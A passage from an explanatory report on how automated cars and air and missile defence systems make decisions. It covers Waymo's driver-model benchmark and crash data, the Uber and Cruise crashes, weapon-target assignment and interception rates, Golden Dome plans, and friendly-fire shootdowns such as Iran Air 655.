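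The model looks for a plan by trying a limited number of combinations of steering, braking and accelerating. It picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy", a score that rises with collisions, harsh manoeuvres, lost speed and leaving the lane, and falls if the plan would reveal useful information. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, a driver followed another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds. When the car in front braked hard, the driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive it, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to switch pedals, a total of 1.4 seconds.

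### How closely ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations.

| Situation | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes hard | Published response times and real-world braking records | Reacted later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was closer, as people do |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | Driving simulator in Leeds, 21 or 22 drives for each of three versions | Usually steered the same way and crashed in the same version, but did not reproduce differences in steering times |
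| A car turns into the driver's path at a junction | Driving simulator in Guelph, Canada, 26 first responses for each of two versions | Median reaction times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two situations, then applied it to the junction without changing its settings. The junction results are therefore the best evidence that the model predicts human behaviour, although they come from small groups in a simulator.

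ReD also reproduces human failures. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Evaluating ten times as many plans reduced that to 52%. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted much faster and avoided every crash in the harder junction test, which people often failed. But reacting early can also be worse, because a driver who swerves at once may hit an oncoming car that returns to its own lane.

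A car that outperforms ReD has outperformed a model of a realistic driver, which is a lower standard than avoiding every avoidable crash. The published tests also covered only conflicts with other vehicles. Schumann and colleagues write that the model needs further perceptual measures before it can represent how drivers notice a pedestrian stepping in from the side, and that it needs more work to handle people hidden behind objects. AEB also struggles in these conditions, and the Santa Monica crash happened in them.

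### Sixteen reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's system with the NIEON model in simulations of fatal crashes that had happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden mistake, first with Waymo's system and then with NIEON. They excluded crashes in which another vehicle hit the responding car from behind, since that car could have done little about them, which left 16 conflicts.

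| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The collision counts would have been equal if just two of the 16 cases had turned out differently. Even if the cases were a random sample of such conflicts, avoiding a collision in 12 of 16 would be consistent with a true avoidance rate from about 48% to 93%. The injury figures are more informative because they also reflect how hard each remaining impact was. Waymo's system left less than half as much serious injury risk as the model, and it had the advantage in every case.

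Waymo developed the car's software and the benchmark, and its researchers ran the comparison. If the modelled driver had responded slightly more slowly or gently, the car would have won by more, and outsiders would find it hard to detect such a choice from the results alone. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) reports that Waymo also uses a modelled attentive driver to set the pass mark in its own tests, which run entirely in simulation. An error in the model could therefore affect what the company considers good enough for the road.

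The human data behind ReD offer some protection against this. So does Waymo's release of the research code for non-commercial use, which lets other researchers check whether ReD behaves like a careful driver in situations that Waymo did not choose.

### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo put the impact speed in Santa Monica at under 6 mph and estimated that it would have been about 14 mph with an attentive human driving. If both the car and the human driver braked at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the human would have had to start about 2 m, or a quarter of a second, later. That is a believable difference between a computer and a person.

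Waymo does not name the model it used, but describes the human driver as "in this same situation", which means already travelling at 17 mph. The next table varies that speed. It assumes that the car took 0.3 seconds to start braking after the girl appeared, that the human driver took 0.25 seconds longer, and that the girl was in the same place each time.

| Driver | Speed on approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
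| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | Stops just short |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph | Stops just short |

A human who approached 5 mph slower would have avoided the collision despite reacting later. Waymo's system would also have avoided it at 15 mph. A careful human's lower speed could therefore have mattered more than Waymo's faster reaction, although the exact results depend on the assumed delays, and the girl might have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived.

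There were good reasons to slow down. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so it had already passed through the same scene. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run or taken another route.

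However, the speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds. Many human drivers probably pass such queues at 17 mph or faster. Investigators could check by measuring drivers' speeds on that street at drop-off time. Those measurements would be a better guide to normal human caution than a model that leaves out the approach.

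In early September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and gave no probable cause or impact speed, so the figure of 6 mph is Waymo's own. NHTSA has not published a finding on whether the car was cautious enough. It asked Waymo how the cars identify school zones and how they detect children and groups of children, according to the questions reproduced in Waymo's reply. These questions concern conflict avoidance, which NIEON leaves out.

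### Crash rates across the fleet

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Loupia (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes and says the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against roughly 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance.

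Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers are easy to get wrong because companies and drivers report crashes differently. Federal rules require Waymo to report bumps that most motorists would never mention to the police. Waymo calculates that 43% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records for human drivers would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

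The insurer-funded IIHS dealt with this in its study by counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). That is almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the IIHS data ended in December 2024.

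The IIHS study is the best independent evidence so far, but it depends on crash reports that the companies themselves submitted. The researchers read 736 reports on automated vehicles (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Waymo's share was much smaller. Its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive), which amounts to only about 64 crashes over the 50 million driverless miles reported in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Chance could easily have made that count 50 or 80, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 61% to 75%, which is a clear advantage for Waymo even at the low end.

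The results also varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had slightly more, but the sample was small. An overall figure depends partly on where a company drives most of its miles, so it could change as the fleet expands even if the software stayed the same.

How much of this advantage comes from quick reactions is unknown. Human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. IIHS found that Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, which a person could often prevent by staying awake and keeping to the speed limit. In simulated crashes, Waymo's system had four collisions, only a third fewer than the six for NIEON, which is never distracted. The simulations and the fleet data measure different things, but the contrast suggests that constant attention and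 steady driving account for a large part of the advantage.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Average crash rates reveal little about how an automated car fails. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a safety driver on board, was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 report.

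| Seconds before impact | Output of the software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | "Other" object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification changes several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first not moving and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" object, partly in the car's path. The software plans to steer round it |
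| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path. It is too late to steer round it, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends. An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the failure began when Uber's software tried to identify her. It did not allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it kept assigning her to other categories. Each time the category changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it treated her at some moments as a stationary object and at others as a vehicle or bicycle staying in its lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. If the software had kept her past positions, it could have predicted that she would cross the car's path, however it classified her.

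Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before emergency braking, and this delay used up almost all the remaining time. Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over.

Under another rule, if the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car only gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced that to roughly 17 to 27 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

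Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements for the investigation. The factory braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who was not watching the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

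Several of these faults were easy to correct. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new version recognised a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber already knew how the crash had happened when it ran this test, so the result shows that it fixed this failure but is weak evidence of how the software would handle others.

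### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard, but still hit her. It stopped with her underneath, then drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital, according to Cummings.

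The first part of this sequence was a difficult emergency that an attentive human might also have failed to avoid. The dragging resulted from a separate decision, made without that time pressure. Cruise said in its recall notice to NHTSA that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The software therefore ordered the car to pull over, which would get it out of traffic after a side collision. The car should have stayed where it was. As in Tempe, the software made a bad choice that followed logically from an identification error.

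The car had enough information to indicate that the pedestrian might be underneath it. Cummings notes that its motion sensors registered an impact just after its camera had detected the pedestrian. It had no sensors that could detect a person underneath, but a driver who saw someone in front of the car, felt a bump and then lost sight of them would get out and look. Cummings attributes the car's failure to computer vision, which "has no memory", but that is too general, since driving software can store the positions of objects it no longer detects. A rule that forbids the car to move after an impact until it has accounted for everyone nearby would need only a few seconds of stored data.

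She also criticises the car's behaviour before the impact, saying it sped up as it approached the place even though its software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance. If so, this was a failure of conflict avoidance like the one alleged in Santa Monica. A cautious driver who sees a pedestrian in another car's path slows down in case something goes wrong, even if their own lane is clear.

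### Phantom braking and crashes from behind

In Cummings's breakdown of the 2023 California crashes, the Cruise crash is the clearest example of a crash that follows unexpected actions by other people. Her examples of missed detections are Waymo cars that hit poles and gates or drove into flooded roads. Lidar can miss long, thin objects and cannot measure the depth of water. Her examples of bad plans include paths that left cyclists too little room.

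The most disputed category is the 50% that Cummings attributes to possible false detections. In these crashes, the automated car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. She treats them as a sign of phantom braking, which also affects ordinary cars with driver assistance. The causes of phantom braking are uncertain. Cummings suggests shadows and a low sun as possible causes and says there is no known way to prevent it.

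She considers the 50% alarming because only about 30% of crashes involving human drivers are of this kind. But the share can rise without such crashes becoming more common. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and were hit from behind 40% less often. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance, including 30 in which they were hit from behind, those reductions would leave 32 crashes, including 18 in which the car was hit from behind. The share would rise to 56% even though the number of these crashes fell.

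We would therefore expect a high share for a car that rarely causes crashes, since other people's mistakes will cause most of the crashes it still has. Cummings's figures cover several companies in one state, while the IIHS result applies only to driverless Waymo cars, so the example does not prove that the rate fell for the cars in her data, but it does show that we cannot conclude the opposite from the 50% figure.

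Waymo's cars may still brake unnecessarily (phantom braking), even though they are hit from behind less often than human drivers. IIHS found that they ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Phantom braking could explain part of that difference, but so could a car's limited control over whoever is following it.

Investigators cannot tell from a rear-end crash alone why the car in front braked. It may have stopped for a child, for a plastic bag that the software correctly detected but should have ignored, or for nothing. In all three cases, the driver behind was too close or too slow to react. To tell the cases apart, investigators need the car's sensor recordings from the seconds before it braked, which companies rarely publish. The 50% is best read as an upper limit on the share of those crashes in which phantom braking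 led to a rear-end collision. It also excludes cases where a car braked for nothing and the driver behind stopped in time, so it doesn't measure how often phantom braking happens.

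## How automated air and missile defences decide to fire

An air defence system goes through the same five steps as a car, but it acts by destroying something and often has to divide a few interceptors among many targets. Engineers therefore split the work into smaller steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar echoes, heat, radio signals | Positions of possible objects |
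| Form a track | Several detections over time | One object's estimated position and speed |
| Identify | The track, transponder replies, flight plans, data from other units | A label such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile |
| Rank by threat | Labelled tracks and a list of places to protect | Threats in order of urgency |
| Assign a weapon | Ranked threats, available interceptors and their chances of hitting | A plan matching weapons to threats |
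| Fire | The plan, plus a person's approval if the operating mode requires it | A launch |
| Assess | Sensor data from after the interception | A judgment that the target is destroyed, still flying or unclear |

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) groups the same work into four stages: sense, communicate, engage and assess the kill.

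Software forms a track by predicting where an object should be at the radar's next look and checking for an echo near that point. Several matches in a row confirm the track. If false echoes appear independently in a given spot on 1% of looks, three in a row should happen once in a million tries. But each extra look uses warning time.

These systems usually rank threats by a score. *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, a US patent, describes an index of the danger each hostile object poses to defended areas. If the index reaches a threshold, the software calculates which weapons could intercept the object and recommends an ordered set of them.

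### Working out what an object is

The most direct evidence that an aircraft is friendly comes from identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or missile battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. Armed forces encrypt their replies so that an enemy cannot easily copy them. Airliners carry civilian transponders, which transmit a code and usually an altitude, both unencrypted.

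A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Suppose that of 1,000 aircraft, 990 are harmless and ten are hostile. If 2% of the harmless aircraft and all of the hostile ones fail to reply, about 20 harmless aircraft and ten hostile ones will be silent, so about two-thirds of the silent aircraft will be harmless.

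Crews and software therefore also use other evidence, such as altitude, speed and route. A cruising airliner flies at about 10 km on a published route, a cruise missile usually stays low, and a long-range ballistic missile follows a high arc at many times the speed of sound. These cues can mislead, since an airliner that has just taken off is also low, and a fighter can fly at an airliner's speed. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher modelled this judgment from studies of US Navy practice and used the model to propose guidelines for the crew's display.

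Data from other units can fill gaps in a ship's own radar data. An aircraft with a longer view may have watched an object take off from a civilian airport before the ship's radar could detect it. But if one ship mislabels a track and shares it, the same wrong label can appear on every screen in the force. Agreement between ships then adds no evidence, because they are all showing the first ship's label.

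An error at this stage can pass through every later step. Suppose two aircraft fly close together and the software attaches a friendly reply to the wrong one. The friendly aircraft then appears as an unknown object. If it is flying home towards the ship, its speed and heading give it a high threat score, and the next program reserves an interceptor for it. Every program after the first mistake has worked as designed, but the operator sees a fast, unknown object approaching and an interceptor reserved for it.

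Ranking objects by threat cannot correct a wrong label, because a threat score measures how dangerous an object would be if it were hostile, not how likely it is to be hostile.

### Dividing interceptors among threats

Weapon assignment is a mathematical problem with a standard form:

minimise Σ V_i × Π (1 − p_ij)

Here V_i is the value of what threat i would destroy, and p_ij is the chance that weapon j would hit threat i. The product over the weapons assigned to that threat is the chance that they all miss. The sum is the expected damage.

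Suppose two missiles are approaching, one threatening something worth 10 and the other something worth 4. The defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting the missile it is fired at.

| Interceptors at the first missile | Interceptors at the second missile | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
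| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

The best plan fires two interceptors at the first missile, which threatens the more valuable target, and one at the second. Each extra interceptor fired at the same missile prevents less damage. Against the first missile, the first interceptor prevents 7 points of damage, the second 2.1 and the third only 0.63, whereas the first interceptor fired at the second missile prevents 2.8.

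Assigning interceptors to threats becomes much harder in a large attack. With 20 different interceptors and ten threats, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible plans, including those that hold some interceptors back. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* summarises research on exact methods and on heuristics, which find a good plan quickly without guaranteeing the best one. It also distinguishes static problems, in which the defender assigns everything at once, from dynamic ones, in which the defender can respond to the results of earlier shots.

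If the defender in the example fires one interceptor at each missile, checks the results and then fires the third at the more dangerous remaining missile, the expected damage falls from 2.1 to about 1.5. Almost half the time, both first shots hit and the third interceptor stays unused. But this approach requires enough time for a second shot and an accurate assessment of the first. Falling debris can look like an intact missile, and a damaged missile may still reach its target.

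The basic formula leaves out the value of keeping an interceptor for later. If the defender values each saved interceptor at 3 points, only the first shot at the first missile is worth taking, and the second missile gets through. US forces have faced this choice in the 2026 war with Iran. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) cites an anonymous US official who said forces let some missiles through to save interceptors, but only if they judged that no US lives were at risk. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* reports an estimate that the US stock of Patriot interceptors fell from about 2,300 before the war to between 759 and 827 in late July.

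The formula takes the labels as given, so it will assign weapons to a friendly aircraft that has been mislabelled as a threat. Suppose the object worth 10 in the example is really a friendly fighter. The optimiser still sends two interceptors at it, which gives a 91% chance of destroying it. Only one is left for the real missile, which then has a 30% chance of getting through, compared with 2.7% if all three interceptors were sent at it. The software would still report an expected damage of 2.1.

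Designers could reduce this risk by giving the firing program the probability that an object is hostile, because a program that receives only the word "hostile" cannot weigh the benefit of a hit against the chance of destroying a friendly aircraft. For example, an object might have a 60% chance of being hostile and a 40% chance of being a friendly aircraft. If hitting a hostile object prevents 10 points of damage and losing a friendly aircraft counts as 30 points, a hit has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 30) = −6, and the system should hold fire.

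### What each system can do without approval

Four well-known systems show how much of this sequence armed forces let machines carry out. Militaries keep the exact settings secret, so public descriptions cover only the general modes.

| System | What it can do without approval for each shot | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's last-resort gun | Detect, track, select, fire and assess | Whether to switch on automatic fire and when to stop it |
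| Aegis, the combat system of US destroyers | In its most automatic mode, fire at tracks that match rules the crew has set | Which rules to activate and, in other modes, whether to fire |
| Patriot, a land-based missile defence | In automatic mode, fire at targets that meet set criteria | Which mode to use, and each shot in semi-automatic mode |
| Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets | Predict where a rocket will land and recommend whether to intercept it | Whether to launch, though accounts differ on how often crews leave this to the system |

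Phalanx, the simplest of these systems, has its own radar and selects targets by movement, such as a fast approach towards the ship, without checking for an IFF reply. Before switching on automatic fire, the crew therefore has to make sure that no friendly aircraft could meet those criteria.

Aegis gives the captain much finer control. Crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that combine features such as an object's speed, height, distance and identity. One rule might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects arriving from a particular direction, while everything else still needs approval. People make the important judgment before the attack, when they have time to discuss it, but they have to anticipate what will fly into the area.

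Patriot can engage both aircraft and ballistic missiles, but crews have better reason to use automatic mode against missiles. A ballistic missile leaves the crew very little time, and few harmless objects move like one. Aircraft usually allow more time, and many are friendly or civilian. However, a faulty track can make an aircraft look like a missile.

Iron Dome does not fire at rockets that it predicts will land on open ground. This saves interceptors and reduces the number of launches that anyone has to approve.

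Armed forces mostly reserve full automation for close-in defence because the arguments for it are strongest there. Crews have the least time to decide, as on the Gravely. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed and distance, so one that does is likely to be a real threat. A gun also reaches only a few kilometres, whereas a long-range interceptor can hit an airliner far from the ship. Waiting is less risky at long range because the crew may get another chance to fire.

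### How often defences stop an attack

Interception rates in the large attacks of 2024 to 2026 varied widely between weapons, countries and months. Impact counts are a useful starting point because outsiders can check some of them against photographs and video. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) covers three Iranian attacks on Israel. In April 2024, about nine of some 120 ballistic missiles hit Israel. A larger and better coordinated attack that October caused 44 or 45 impacts. In the war of June 2025, researchers identified 50 to 60 impacts from about 500 missiles.

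These counts depend on more than how well the defences work. Some missiles fail without being intercepted, and Iran used more reliable ones in October 2024. In June 2025, Israel destroyed launchers on the ground, which kept the attacks smaller and easier to defend against.

Official rates are more common. CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* reports Israel's own figures for June 2025. For the opening days of the 2026 war, The National (2026) gives counts for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Asianet Newsable gives rates for Qatar. The Ukrainian figures come from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, and from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats during large-scale attacks* (2026).

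| Defender and period | Ballistic missiles stopped | Drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, June 2025 | 86% | 99% |
| UAE, first week of the 2026 war | 93% | 94% |
| Qatar, first days of the 2026 war | 97% (all missiles) | 72% |
| Ukraine, April 2026 | 17% | 89% |
| Ukraine, June 2026 | 40% | 90% |

At the Israeli rate, about 77 of 550 missiles would have got through, more than the 50 to 60 impacts that researchers found. The researchers may have missed some impacts, or the two counts may use different definitions.

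An interception rate can change depending on which missiles are counted. The UAE detected 205 ballistic missiles and destroyed 190, while 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. That is a rate of 93%. If the defence deliberately ignored the 13 heading for the sea, it stopped 190 of the 192 it needed to stop, or 99%. The number that landed in the country is often more useful than either percentage. By that measure, drones were the bigger problem, as 74 fell inside the country.

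No independent source has confirmed most of these figures, and governments have reasons to make their defences look good. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the rates from the UAE and Kuwait, but finds them consistent with Ukrainian rates. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026), a later assessment, also draws on officially released information, so it is only a partial check.

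Ukraine's defence ministry reported stopping 89% of all weapons in large attacks in June 2026, but this average can be misleading because most of those weapons were drones. Results against ballistic missiles vary widely from one night to the next. Ukrinform's *Patriot intercepts 14 of 18 ballistic missiles* reports a 78% success rate in one attack, while the Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026) reports that Ukraine downed two of 18 on a night in January 2026.

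Interceptor supply probably explains much of the variation in the interception rate. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung links the fall to 17% in April to shortages of Patriot interceptors after heavy use in the Iran war. A missile that gets through lowers the rate equally whether the defence fired and missed or had no interceptor to fire. The rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the software made good decisions.

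Even the basic figures differ between sources. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (Jensen and Atalan, 2026) puts Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles in 2026 at 10.2%, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives an average of 37% for the first quarter. The gap is so large that the two rates probably measure different things. The foundation also counted 7,717 weapons fired at Ukraine in May 2026, while the ministry's figure is more than 8,300.

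Defenders often fire several interceptors at one target, so a high interception rate does not show that each interceptor is accurate. If a defence fires two interceptors at every missile and stops 90% of the missiles, each interceptor needs only about a 68% chance of hitting, assuming that misses are independent.

Interception also does not always prevent damage. JINSA (2026), a US defence think tank, writes that more than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel in the 2026 war carried cluster munitions, which scattered damage over wide areas even when the defence hit the missile. Interception rates also leave out mistaken engagements. The Jerusalem Post reported one such case, in which Kuwait shot down three US F-15E fighters on March 1, 2026.

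### Where machine learning is entering

Developers are proposing machine learning for several steps of the sequence. A neural network can classify radar or infrared signals, score threats based on past examples, or suggest a weapon assignment faster than an exact calculation could. But there is little public evidence that such a network makes the final firing decision in any major missile defence system now in service. Fielded systems often still use simple rules to assign weapons, partly because they run quickly.

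The case for machine learning differs from step to step. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, say that predictions deserve extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data. They give the prediction of a ballistic missile's impact point as one that meets this standard. A prediction of whether an approaching aircraft intends to attack does not meet it, because intent depends on what the pilot and commanders are thinking.

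Recent wars have eased the shortage of data from real attacks. According to the head of US Central Command, quoted by TWZ, US and partner forces intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Recordings of those engagements could help train and test new software. But they mostly show Iranian weapons in one region, so software trained on them might do worse elsewhere.

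Cruz and colleagues identify further risks in AI that advises air-defence crews. Its training data may be old or wrong, crews may distrust good advice, and two AI aids may recommend different actions. If that happens during an attack, someone has to choose between them, which takes up seconds the software was meant to save.

### Plans for the Golden Dome

The largest new project is Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system that would link sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that military leaders expect AI to play a key role in its command system. The Pentagon has not published the design, so outsiders cannot tell which steps AI would perform.

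According to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more automation as the threat accelerates. They object that his statement does not specify who decides that the threat has accelerated or which engagements the system may then carry out by itself.

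Time is especially short for the planned interceptors in orbit, which would have to hit a missile while its rocket is still burning. An intercontinental missile's rocket burns for roughly three to five minutes. On Blair's timeline, US warning teams need four minutes to report how confident they are that an attack is under way, so the usual process would finish too late for many of these intercepts.

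Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing and rehearsing the rules in advance, as Israel does for its public warnings. In Israel, a radar detection can set off sirens within seconds without anyone's approval. The comparison is useful for speed but weaker for risk, because a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, while a false launch order could destroy another country's peaceful space rocket.

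The programme has mostly announced contracts and tests. More than 2,400 companies have qualified to compete for work under a contract worth up to $151 billion, but none is guaranteed an order. Another 12 companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype space-based interceptors by 2028, though these prototypes would still be some way from a working defence.

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who write from an industry perspective, argue that the government has paid for sensors and weapons but "has not yet bought the decision", meaning the rules and software that connect them. That may be too strong, since DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that nine companies are already helping to develop the command network, and that the first two large tests checked its software and its links between sensors and weapons. Even if those links deliver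 data to a weapon in time, the system could still choose the wrong target.

Golden Dome officials plan larger tests over the next year, if funding lasts. The programme's projected budget is $180 billion, although some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. In November, its deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed from fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

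## When defences shot down the wrong aircraft

Crews of automated air defences have shot down airliners and friendly jets several times since 1988. Some acted on a wrong label from the software, while others misread correct data or did not know that their equipment had failed.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Both airliners and Iranian military aircraft used the airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

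The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes the recorded data, in which the aircraft climbs steadily, gradually gains speed and sends a civilian transponder code throughout. The crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. When Rogers fired, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and climbing, but the crew's last reports put it at about 7,800 feet and descending.

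The fighter label came from an operator who reported a military transponder code associated with F-14s. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team thought the operator's equipment had still been interrogating the area around the airport after the airliner left, and had picked up a military aircraft there.

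The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew expected an attack and took the altitude readings as evidence of one. The large screens also showed each track without its altitude, so somebody had to compare successive readings on a smaller console to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Analysts have since suggested that a crew member may have read correct data about the wrong plane. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and the old number had passed to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude.

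Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, argued that these errors did not decide the outcome. When Rogers heard, 20 to 30 seconds before the launch, that the aircraft was descending, he already had permission to fire. Crowe said that without the false military code, the plane would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile" (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). He also said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

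If Crowe was right, the deeper fault was the rule that an unidentified aircraft counted as hostile until shown otherwise, which set a very low threshold for firing. When a mistake would kill about as many people as a successful attack, the cost rule described earlier requires a probability of about 50% that the aircraft is hostile. A plane leaving a shared airport along a civilian route would normally fall far short of that. But Crowe's argument also suited the Navy, because it made the crew's mistakes matter less. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure of an officer whom the inquiry had faulted for passing on information without checking it properly.

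The crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Their task was easier because the Sides was not in a gunfight, but their judgment shows that the available data supported the right answer.

More time might not have saved the airliner. Rogers had first planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about half that distance away. Waiting helps only if it brings better evidence, and the reports reaching him were getting worse.

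### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

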